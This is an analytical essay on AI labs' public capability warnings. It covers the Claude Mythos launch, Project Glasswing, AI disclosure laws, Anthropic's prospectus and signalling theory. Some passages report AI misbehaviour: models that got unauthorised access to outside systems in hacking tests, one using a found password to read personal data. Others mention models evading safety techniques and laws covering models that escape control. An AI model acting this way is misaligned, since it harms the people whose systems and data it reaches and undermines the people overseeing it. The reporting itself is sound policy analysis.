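The first round of Project Glasswing did not include the power, water or healthcare sectors. They joined when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original group of roughly 50 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These sectors arguably needed the longest notice. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that the equipment that helps run a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder to patch than an ordinary computer.

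Normally the government would relay a lab's warning to companies like these, with CISA alerting utilities and helping them decide what to fix first. In April 2026, however, CISA was short of staff, and the administration was in court with the company that had issued the warning. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, told Axios that meetings with industry are usually a waste of time unless agencies have people to turn them into policy.

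### The price of secrecy

The partners who did have access could not at first freely share what they learned, because of confidentiality agreements they had requested when the programme began. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* describes how Anthropic, under pressure, later revised these agreements so that partners could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. The original terms were reasonable, since a company that reveals its unpatched flaws invites attacks, but they could also prevent a bank from telling a smaller bank about a problem they shared.

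Private notice keeps attackers from learning about a particular unpatched flaw, which is why Anthropic published hashes instead of details in April. It does much less to hide a general ability. Anthropic had already reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was running attacks with Claude, so sophisticated attackers hardly needed the Mythos announcement to learn that AI could help them. The leak had also revealed this model 12 days before the launch. Less capable criminals may have learned more from the publicity, which is a real drawback of publishing.

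The concern about markets is weaker. Capital Brief described Mythos as a model that had spooked regulators and markets, so publication evidently had some effect on investors. A public announcement may frighten investors, but it reaches them all at the same time, whereas private notice would only have let a few firms learn the same bad news first. The Glasswing partners, which included the bank JPMorganChase, knew before the announcement about a risk to almost every listed company.

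### How software security handles the choice

Security researchers face a similar choice when they find a flaw in someone else's software. They usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately to the vendor, allow a fixed period for a repair (commonly 90 days), and then publish. The private period protects users while the vendor works, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. The deadline can also cause friction. In 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software on schedule, before Microsoft had fixed it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, as Tech Brew recalls.

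The economics paper *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner who acts in the public interest and chooses how long a vendor has before a flaw can be made public. The length of that period affects how quickly the vendor develops a patch and how good the patch is. In such a model, publication serves preparedness even though the vendor, who is best able to act, already knows about the flaw.

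Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether publication has this effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT), which handles reports of flaws, they estimated the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment if it had not already done so. Publication raised that chance nearly two and a half times, for example from 1% on a particular day to almost 2.5%. It also mattered who published, since vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT had disclosed than to those it had not. They also responded faster to severe flaws than to minor ones.

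Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) looked again at the data, which covers flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, vendors took longer to patch published flaws than private ones, perhaps because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post estimates that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer on average. The gap was around 90% for minor flaws and only 13% for severe ones. These figures deserve little weight, because the post itself calls the arithmetic "hand waving", the model explains little of the variation, and the result would be the opposite if the model's main variable means what the post says. Still, publicity plausibly matters least for severe flaws, because vendors already take those seriously.

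Arora and colleagues' result undermines the last step of the sceptical argument. Even after briefing everyone who matters, a lab might publish simply because people often put off acting on warnings they hear in private. Officials also risk less embarrassment by ignoring a confidential briefing than by ignoring a danger that voters have read about.

However, the comparison fits some parts of the Mythos announcement better than others. When Anthropic described individual flaws that the maintainers had already patched, it was acting as researchers ordinarily do. But it also warned that AI could now find such flaws in large numbers, and no vendor could patch that problem. Thousands of separate organisations had to respond, and none would feel that the publication was aimed at it in particular. No deadline had passed either, because nobody could have fixed the problem in 90 days.

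The incentives also differ. A researcher who publishes a flaw usually embarrasses another company, whereas a lab that publishes a capability warning is describing its own product and can attract buyers by doing so. Arora and colleagues measured how vendors behaved after someone disclosed flaws in their products. Their result gives a reason to expect that public pressure leads the recipients of a warning to act, but it cannot show that the lab applied the pressure for the recipients' benefit.

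### What the briefings leave unexplained

A critic can accept that private briefings could not reach the water companies, that secrecy had already failed, and that publicity makes slow organisations move, and still argue that a plain notice would have been enough. It would have described which attacks were becoming easier and how soon criminals might be able to carry them out, and told readers to install updates faster. Anthropic published advice of that kind in its technical post, so the critic asks why it also needed superlatives and a press campaign.

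There is good evidence that Anthropic planned both before the leak. The draft that Nolan described had headings and a publication date, like a page for a product launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the draft existed in two versions that differed only in the model's name, Mythos or Capybara. Anthropic described these files as early drafts of content it was considering for publication. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and reported much higher scores in coding and academic reasoning as well as cybersecurity. The leaked files also contained plans for a retreat at an English manor house, where Dario Amodei would join the heads of large European companies and guests would try unreleased Claude features.

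The launch included a video, benchmark charts and quotations from partners. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not releasing commercially. The card is weaker evidence of promotion than the rest of the launch, because withholding a model is no reason to withhold its test results, and outsiders would have had more reason to complain if Anthropic had withheld both.

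The usual reply is that the danger was real. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* accepts that the charge of a publicity stunt could be partly true, since the claims would excite customers. But the law firm considers it naive and dangerous to dismiss the warning, and cites UK AISI's tests. Those tests are a good reason to heed the warning, but they do not explain why the lab presented it as it did.

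A better defence is that some of the superlatives were useful. In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". If that was correct, security chiefs needed to know it, because experience with older models would have been a poor guide to what was coming. Strong language can also get busy readers to open a document they would otherwise ignore. But this defence covers only what Anthropic wrote about hacking. The academic reasoning scores and the choice between two brand names make sense as preparations for selling a model, and would not have helped anyone protect a water system.

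## Which disclosures does the law require?

A disclosure that the law requires is poor evidence of the lab's motives for publishing it. This hardly mattered in the United States before 2026, because no AI-specific statute required OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, its biology post, or Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign. By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, California required some safety reporting.

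### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It imposes duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These larger labs must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Every covered lab must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A larger lab's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes this information is enough. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion in property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons, commits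 a crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escapes control.

California's legislature acknowledged in the act that the major labs already published frameworks voluntarily. Since January 2026, the law has required them to keep one online. The state can also penalise a large lab for breaking its framework, although the lab still writes the framework itself.

The law may partly explain the Mythos system card. Under SB 53, a lab "deploys" a model when it gives outsiders access to use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The Glasswing partners were looking for flaws in their own software, which sounds more like use than evaluation. If so, and if the computing power used to train the model exceeded the law's threshold, Anthropic had to publish a report even though it was withholding the model from general sale. The timing fits this explanation less well, because many partners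 had access for weeks before the card appeared, though Anthropic may have regarded those weeks as evaluation. Even if the duty applied, it would cover a summary of risk assessments, not a launch video or a 240-page document.

SB 53 also requires labs to report some information to the government privately. Large labs must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All covered labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary that names no company, and it may pass incident reports to the federal government.

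OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to tell the public about the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the act's definition of a critical incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified, but even if it did, OpenAI would only have had to file a confidential report.

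The law also bars a lab from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and this ban is not limited to official reports. It seems to cover blog posts and interviews, and to forbid exaggerating a danger as well as hiding one. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large lab's annual revenue, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The ban should discourage labs from fabricating claims, but it does little about true warnings written to impress customers.

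### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required none of the warnings issued in 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version, signed in March, borrows California's size thresholds and most of its publication rules. The main difference is that labs will have to report critical incidents sooner, within 72 hours of establishing that one occurred or having good reason to believe it did. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Labs will also send that office quarterly summaries of internal risk, which it must let them file confidentially. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

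The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allows the European Commission to fine their providers from August 2026. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

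Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The public receives much less. The Act requires a public summary of each model's training data, but signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of how large companies disclose AI risks, describes the Act's disclosure duties more generally as notices to individual users and technical documents for regulators.

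| Regime in December 2026 | To the public | To officials in confidence | Deadline for incidents | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Framework; report with each new model | Quarterly summaries of internal risk; incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Quarterly summaries of internal risk; incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
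| EU AI Act, in force, with a voluntary Code | Training-data summary; under the Code, other summaries where needed | Under the Code, framework and model reports; incidents | No undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Under all three regimes, the most sensitive information goes to officials, and the public gets frameworks and summaries. This gives some support to the sceptics who want labs to use private channels. But those officials work for state agencies and the AI Office, and none of the rules requires a lab to warn a water company or a hospital.

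### The federal gap and the White House accord

Congress could replace the state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June that would override state laws for three years, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft in September that would also override them. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state rules to survive November's midterm elections, though they think a federal standard could follow. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

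The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies accepted deadlines. Each is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, though *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing the date carries no penalty. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could eventually give outsiders a reason to trust a lab's warnings, but only if it were free to publish.

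### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law provides a test of whether labs' warnings are sincere, which the safety statutes do not. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. A company may be liable for a material misstatement or a misleading half-truth. If Anthropic's executives regarded their public warnings as advertising, they had a reason to drop or weaken them in their disclosures to investors.

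Anthropic kept the warnings in its full prospectus, which became public on 26 October. It had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, according to Anthropic's announcement (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Anthropic says exists "within our organization" too. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows that the section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's.

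The filing describes the same kind of danger as Anthropic's public warnings but is less specific about its likelihood and timing. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's warning that month about a swarm of AI agents also gave a time frame. The nearest equivalent in the filing is a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". None of the passages that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote gives a probability or a date for catastrophe. Lawyers have good reason to keep such numbers out of a prospectus, so the omission does not show that Amodei and Hubinger were exaggerating.

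Anthropic told investors bluntly that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they act as their developers intend) might decline. It warned that capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills reports that it also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the public about three models in July. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to obtain administrator rights, and then accessed someone's personal information. These admissions are hard to explain as advertising, since customers and investors would not welcome them.

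Anthropic's Risk Report is less alarming. In August 2026 the company raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a market report on Webull, a share-trading platform. This is compatible with Amodei's 10% to 25%, because the Risk Report covers Anthropic's existing models, while Amodei was estimating where AI as a whole might lead. But readers who see only one of these statements could form very different ideas of what Anthropic believes, depending on which one they see.

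The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent the danger for publicity, but its weight is limited because a company has much more to fear from omitting a risk than from listing one that never materialises. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that companies' cybersecurity disclosures became less predictive of later breaches after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began listing the risk whether or not they were exposed to it. Including the warning is therefore only modest evidence of Anthropic's sincerity, though omitting it would have been strong evidence against.

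The filing is also not independent of the public warnings, because once Amodei and Hubinger had spoken, leaving out extinction would itself have been risky. Before the prospectus became public, the website The State of AI pointed out that Hubinger's statement would contradict any filing that played down the risk, and predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in more conventional terms. Anthropic did so in part, describing falling behind on safety as a source of "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", but it also referred to existential risk directly. The prospectus is also a sales document, in which the founders tell prospective shareholders that they started Anthropic largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

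### How other companies disclose AI risk

Two studies from late 2026 show how unusual Anthropic's filing is. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies involved in at least one incident. They used AI models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against human coding. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

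In half of these cases, the company did not mention the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Disclosure covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The researchers conclude that filings record risks to the company rather than to the people its systems harm. Weapons and cyberattacks, the subject of most capability warnings, were among the better-covered types of risk. The share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. These figures overstate how much companies disclose, because a general sentence about a type of risk counted as disclosure.

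Saeri and colleagues looked beyond securities filings. They gathered 539 annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and recorded which of the same 24 risks each company acknowledged. An AI model did the initial coding and people checked the results. Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%).

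Across all 24 risks, the researchers found no correlation between how severe experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it. Among the 100 largest companies, 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, but only four acknowledged dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and none acknowledged the risk of companies racing each other at the expense of safety. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned misalignment.

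Both studies leave out unlisted labs, including OpenAI and, during the periods they cover, Anthropic. But they provide a baseline. If talking about catastrophe were reliably good for business, more of the listed developers would presumably do it. Such talk might still suit a company like Anthropic, whose reputation rests on taking safety seriously.

### What labs still choose

The American statutes require labs to publish a report on a new model by the day of its release, but labs are free to speak earlier. OpenAI, for example, published a post about Astra in August 2026, while the model was still in development. SB 53 might have required a confidential summary of the risks of using Astra internally, but it did not require a public post.

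Labs also largely choose their own tone. A plain summary of test results satisfies SB 53, so Anthropic chose the superlatives in its draft announcement of Mythos. Labs also choose whether to brief the press, and no statute required OpenAI's or Anthropic's executives to talk to Axios.

Forecasts about models that do not exist yet are the most lightly regulated disclosures. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a lab releases a model, and it defines a frontier model as one already trained. Even its ban on misleading statements may therefore not cover predictions about unbuilt models. If SB 53 had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI could still have said nothing about the biological abilities of its upcoming models.

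## When is a public warning more credible than a private one?

Since the law leaves labs free to make forecasts and choose their tone, readers have to judge how much of a warning to believe. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, using job applicants, salesmen and central banks as examples. They usually assume that the speaker is self-interested and that listeners know what the speaker stands to gain, and ask whether listeners can still learn anything. In this sense, a warning is credible if it changes the beliefs of someone who knows why the lab might exaggerate.

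### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Suppose an official thinks a lab's new model has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous. The lab will issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the model is dangerous. It will still warn with probability 0.6 if the model is harmless, because it welcomes the publicity either way. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and labs would warn about 270 of those and 420 of the 700 harmless ones. Only 270 of the 690 warnings would be true, so a warning should raise the official's estimate from 0.3 to just 0.39.

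Now suppose false warnings start to do serious harm to the labs that issue them, and the probability that a lab warns when there is no real danger falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Labs would issue 70 false warnings alongside the 270 true ones, and a warning would raise a reader's estimate of the probability of danger to 0.79, even if its wording stayed the same. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much likelier a lab is to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. Here that ratio rises from 1.5 to 9.

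A burden on issuing warnings makes them more credible only if it falls mainly on false ones. If new paperwork halved the chance that a lab warns, to 0.45 when the danger is real and 0.3 when it is not, an official who heard a warning should still put the probability of danger at 0.39. Deterring false warnings also makes silence more reassuring. An official who hears nothing should lower the probability of danger to about 0.10 if false warnings carry little penalty, and to about 0.05 if they carry a heavy one.

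Much of the dispute about labs' motives is about the 0.6, the probability that a lab would issue a warning even if its model were safe. Someone who thinks labs warn purely for publicity would raise it to 0.9, the same as the probability of a warning if the model were dangerous. A warning would then not be evidence either way, and the belief that the model is dangerous would stay at 0.3. Suspecting hype is therefore a reason to disregard a warning, but not to conclude that the model is safe.

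By the same arithmetic, a lab's warning adds little once an independent tester has reported danger. Suppose a government institute reports danger with probability 0.9 when danger exists and 0.1 when it does not. Its report alone would raise belief in the danger from 0.3 to 0.79. If the lab had also issued a warning that carried little risk for the lab itself, and the two made their mistakes independently, belief would reach 0.85.

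### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no penalty for making it and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. It can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer can believe her if she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, because she then has no reason to lie. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

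Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cases where the speaker wants to exaggerate somewhat. They found that the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and that listeners do better when their interests are closer to the speaker's.

Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and a lab always wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Readers can't trust an exact figure from this lab, because if they believed it, the lab would add 0.1, and if they subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the lab would add 0.2. But the lab can still credibly say whether danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). Readers would take "low" to mean about 0.15 and "high" to mean about 0.65. If the true level is 0.2, the lab wants readers to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low".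 If the lab wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these two words are no longer credible.

A rough category can therefore be more believable than a precise score when nobody can check either. This favours simple labels such as OpenAI's "High", although that label also carries obligations, which make it more than cheap talk. The undated forecast in OpenAI's biology post is much closer to cheap talk, so its credibility depends on how far the lab's interests differ from its readers'.

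In theory, listeners may also ignore all cheap talk, which leaves the speaker no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin consider this implausible when both sides share a language and have little reason to deceive each other. They add that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. If that holds for companies, a cynical reader will learn too little from their warnings. But companies may be less candid in a press release edited by several departments than people are in conversation.

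### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that is believable because someone for whom the claim was false would not gain from it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses education as its example. Half of the workers in its model might produce 1 unit and half 2 units, and employers pay workers what they seem to be worth. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers treat anyone with at least *y*\* of education as worth 2.

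The less productive workers will not get the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold if *y*\* is between 1 and 2, and employers can then tell the groups apart even if education has taught the workers nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

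A lab might send this signal by delaying a model's release. Suppose a reputation for having a dangerous model is worth 10 to any lab. A month's delay costs 8 if the model is harmless, because the lab could have been selling it, but only 4 if the model is dangerous, because the lab would have needed time to build safeguards anyway. A delay of between 1.25 and 2.5 months is then worthwhile only if the model is dangerous. With a shorter delay, a lab with a harmless model would gain by bluffing, and with a longer one, even a lab with a dangerous model would lose more than it gained.

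Withholding a model is good evidence of danger only if the lab could have made money from it. If a harmless model is also a poor product, a lab gives up little by withholding it, so the delay might cost a bluffing lab less than an honest one. Whether labs have taken costly steps of this kind has to be judged from their conduct, not from a theoretical model.

Spence's signalling theory is about people, such as job seekers, who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. He noted that more prominent participants can rely on reputation instead of costly signals. Labs publish constantly, so a false alarm now could make people less likely to believe them later. But reputation keeps a speaker honest only if listeners eventually learn the truth. An undated forecast is hard to prove wrong, and a true warning may look exaggerated if defenders respond well enough to prevent the attack.

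### What silence reveals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap-talk models with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. If the seller says only that there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

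The same logic applies to a lab with a verifiable danger score. Suppose scores from 1 to 5 are equally likely and officials impose stricter controls on models they think are more dangerous. If every lab stays silent, officials will assume the average score, 3. Labs that scored 1 or 2 would rather publish, and once they do, the average among the silent labs rises to 4. Labs that scored 3 then publish, which raises the average to 4.5, so labs that scored 4 publish too. Officials can then infer that any lab still silent scored 5.

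In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) called the listener's attitude in such situations "extreme skepticism" and said it depends on the listener being able to detect when someone is withholding information. Readers have good reason to be suspicious if a lab normally publishes hacking results in its system cards and omits them for one model, but they can infer much less from its silence about an unreleased model if nobody outside the lab knows whether it has been tested.

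The unravelling argument also requires listeners to agree on which results the lab would want to hide. With AI models they may not, because different audiences want different things. Investors might take a missing hacking score to mean that the model is weak, while officials take it to mean that the model is dangerous.

Milgrom also considers buyers who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the facts he left out are no better than the worst one he reported. Few people read all of a 240-page system card. If a lab chooses a handful of results for its launch page, a sensible reader should assume they are the most impressive ones, even if every one is accurate.

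These models assume that senders cannot lie, whereas cheap-talk models assume that they can lie without penalty. Capability warnings fall somewhere in between. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so some lies carry a penalty, but readers still cannot verify much of what a lab says about an unreleased model.

### Two audiences at once

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a private claim is credible in some circumstances but not in others, whereas the critics of public warnings assume that the government would believe a lab that gave it the same warning privately. In the paper's model, a speaker knows which of two situations is real and makes a claim to two audiences, either separately or together. Each audience then chooses an action.

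A lab's model may be dangerous or harmless, and the lab's audiences are investors and the government. The lab gains or loses something when an audience believes the model is dangerous rather than harmless. A warning is informative if the lab wants its audience to believe the model is dangerous only when it is. A public warning reaches both audiences, so the lab's incentive to give one depends on the sum of its gains and losses from each.

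| Case and audience | Payoff if the model is dangerous | Payoff if it is harmless | Can the audience learn from the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: investors in private | +10 | +10 | No, any lab would warn |
| A: government in private | −4 | −14 | No, no lab would warn |
| A: both in public | +6 | −4 | Yes |
| B: investors in private | +10 | +10 | No, any lab would warn |
| B: government in private | +2 | −3 | Yes |
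| B: both in public | +12 | +7 | No, any lab would warn |

In Case A, the government restricts labs whose models it considers dangerous. The restrictions cost a lab more if its model is harmless, because it could otherwise have sold the model at once. In private, a lab would always tell officials that its model is safe and investors that it is powerful. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. The +10 from investors makes it worthwhile for a lab with a dangerous model to admit the danger, while the −14 from the government deters a lab with a harmless model from claiming it is dangerous. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". Their example is a firm that wants to seem profitable to its bond raters and poor to its union.

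Case A supports publication, though probably not for a reason the labs' defenders would choose. The commercial gain makes the warning credible, because without it a lab with a dangerous model would keep quiet. But this works only if the investors' reaction is worth between 4 and 14. Below that range no lab would warn in public, and above it every lab would.

In Case B, the critics' case, the government helps a lab that has a dangerous model, perhaps by protecting it from theft, but a false alarm only brings inspections and delays. Officials can therefore believe a private warning. If the warning is public, the lab's gain of 10 from investors outweighs the loss of 3 from a false alarm, so a lab with a harmless model would also warn. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and give the example of diplomats who can negotiate honestly in private but only posture in public. If a lab in Case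 B briefed officials and published a launch page, the officials should listen to the briefing and ignore the page. The public statement would become informative if the investors' reaction were worth less than 3 to the lab.

### Telling the cases apart

How the government treats a lab it believes matters most. The lab's position resembles Case A if the government mainly delays releases and adds rules, and Case B if it mainly offers help, contracts or influence. Anthropic's private briefings before the Mythos launch seem to fit Case B, since no lab would volunteer such a warning in Case A. But they are weak evidence, because Anthropic was already planning to publish and officials would soon have read about the danger anyway. California requires large labs to file confidential risk summaries, which suggests that its legislators did not expect labs to volunteer everything.

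The consequences of a false alarm also matter. If OpenAI wrongly designated a model as Critical, the required safeguards could slow a harmless product. A forecast doesn't trigger any required safeguards. The same lab could therefore be in Case A when it announces a threshold and in Case B, or something worse, when it makes a forecast.

The commercial gain determines the result in both cases, and it probably differs between labs. A lab that investors already regard as a leader may gain little from another frightening announcement and may even prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who must choose between two candidates for promotion and keeps both by not revealing who will get the job. Similarly, if investors already assume that a lab's model is powerful and officials assume that it is safe, the lab in Case A gets +10 by staying silent but only +6 by issuing an honest public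 warning. Case A therefore shows how a public warning can be credible, but it does not guarantee that a lab will issue one.

Finally, officials may be able to test the model. When CAISI or UK AISI examines a model before release, the lab's private claim is more credible because the agency can refute it if it is false. Testing considerably strengthens the critics' argument, at least for the agencies that see the results.

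### Limits of the two-audience model

Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out reputation, and they assume that each audience cares only about the truth and its own action. Real investors also care what the government does, because their +10 could disappear if officials blocked a model's release. In the setup, the lab also knows for certain whether its model is dangerous, whereas OpenAI said in its August 2026 post only that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Neither audience includes attackers, so a public message can be credible and still do more harm than good.

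With only two possible situations, the speaker reveals either everything or nothing, but Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, allow for a continuous range. In their model, a speaker addressing two audiences in public behaves as if facing one listener whose interests are the average of theirs. Incentives to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions can therefore cancel out, making an honest public statement possible. They also found that combining public and private messages often conveys more than using either alone. The public statement prevents the speaker from telling each audience a different lie, and the private messages add details suited to each. A lab might therefore publish the general danger and brief officials on the details, rather than choosing between a public and a private warning.

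Farrell and Gibbons prove that a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together, but they assume the speaker has only two possible types. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allows three types and finds cases where private messages are informative but no public message is credible. Three types are arguably more realistic for an AI lab, whose model might be harmless, moderately dangerous or extremely dangerous, so McLean's result helps the critics' case.

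Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* offers some experimental support for the basic idea. When people played such games in a laboratory, speakers conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages. Adding a second audience also changed what speakers told the first. But the experimenters set the payoffs, and nobody knows the payoffs for a real AI lab nearly as well. Listeners who misjudge them may believe a bluff or dismiss an honest warning.

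### Knowing that others know

A public warning can be useful even to people who have already heard the same thing privately. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argues that people need common knowledge when each wants to act only if others do. He cites the advertisement that introduced Apple's Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was incompatible with others, so it was worth buying only if many other people bought it too. The advertisement told viewers about the Macintosh and showed them that millions of others were hearing about it.

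Suppose two vendors make connected parts of a hospital's computer system, and an attacker can get in through whichever part is weaker. Each vendor can strengthen its part at a cost of 3, but it gets a benefit of 5 only if both do so. A vendor therefore gains 2 if both act and loses 3 if it acts alone, so it will act only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to.

Suppose a lab warns both vendors privately without telling either that it has warned the other, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other has heard. Even if any vendor that heard the warning were sure to act, the expected result of acting would be 5 × 0.5 − 3, a loss of 0.5, so neither vendor acts even though both know about the danger. If vendor A then learns that B was warned, but B still doesn't know whether A was, B still won't act. A can work this out, so A doesn't act either.

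A public warning removes these doubts, and each vendor can then act, expecting the other to do the same. But if each expects the other to do nothing, doing nothing is still the best choice, so the vendors may also need a deadline or a promise.

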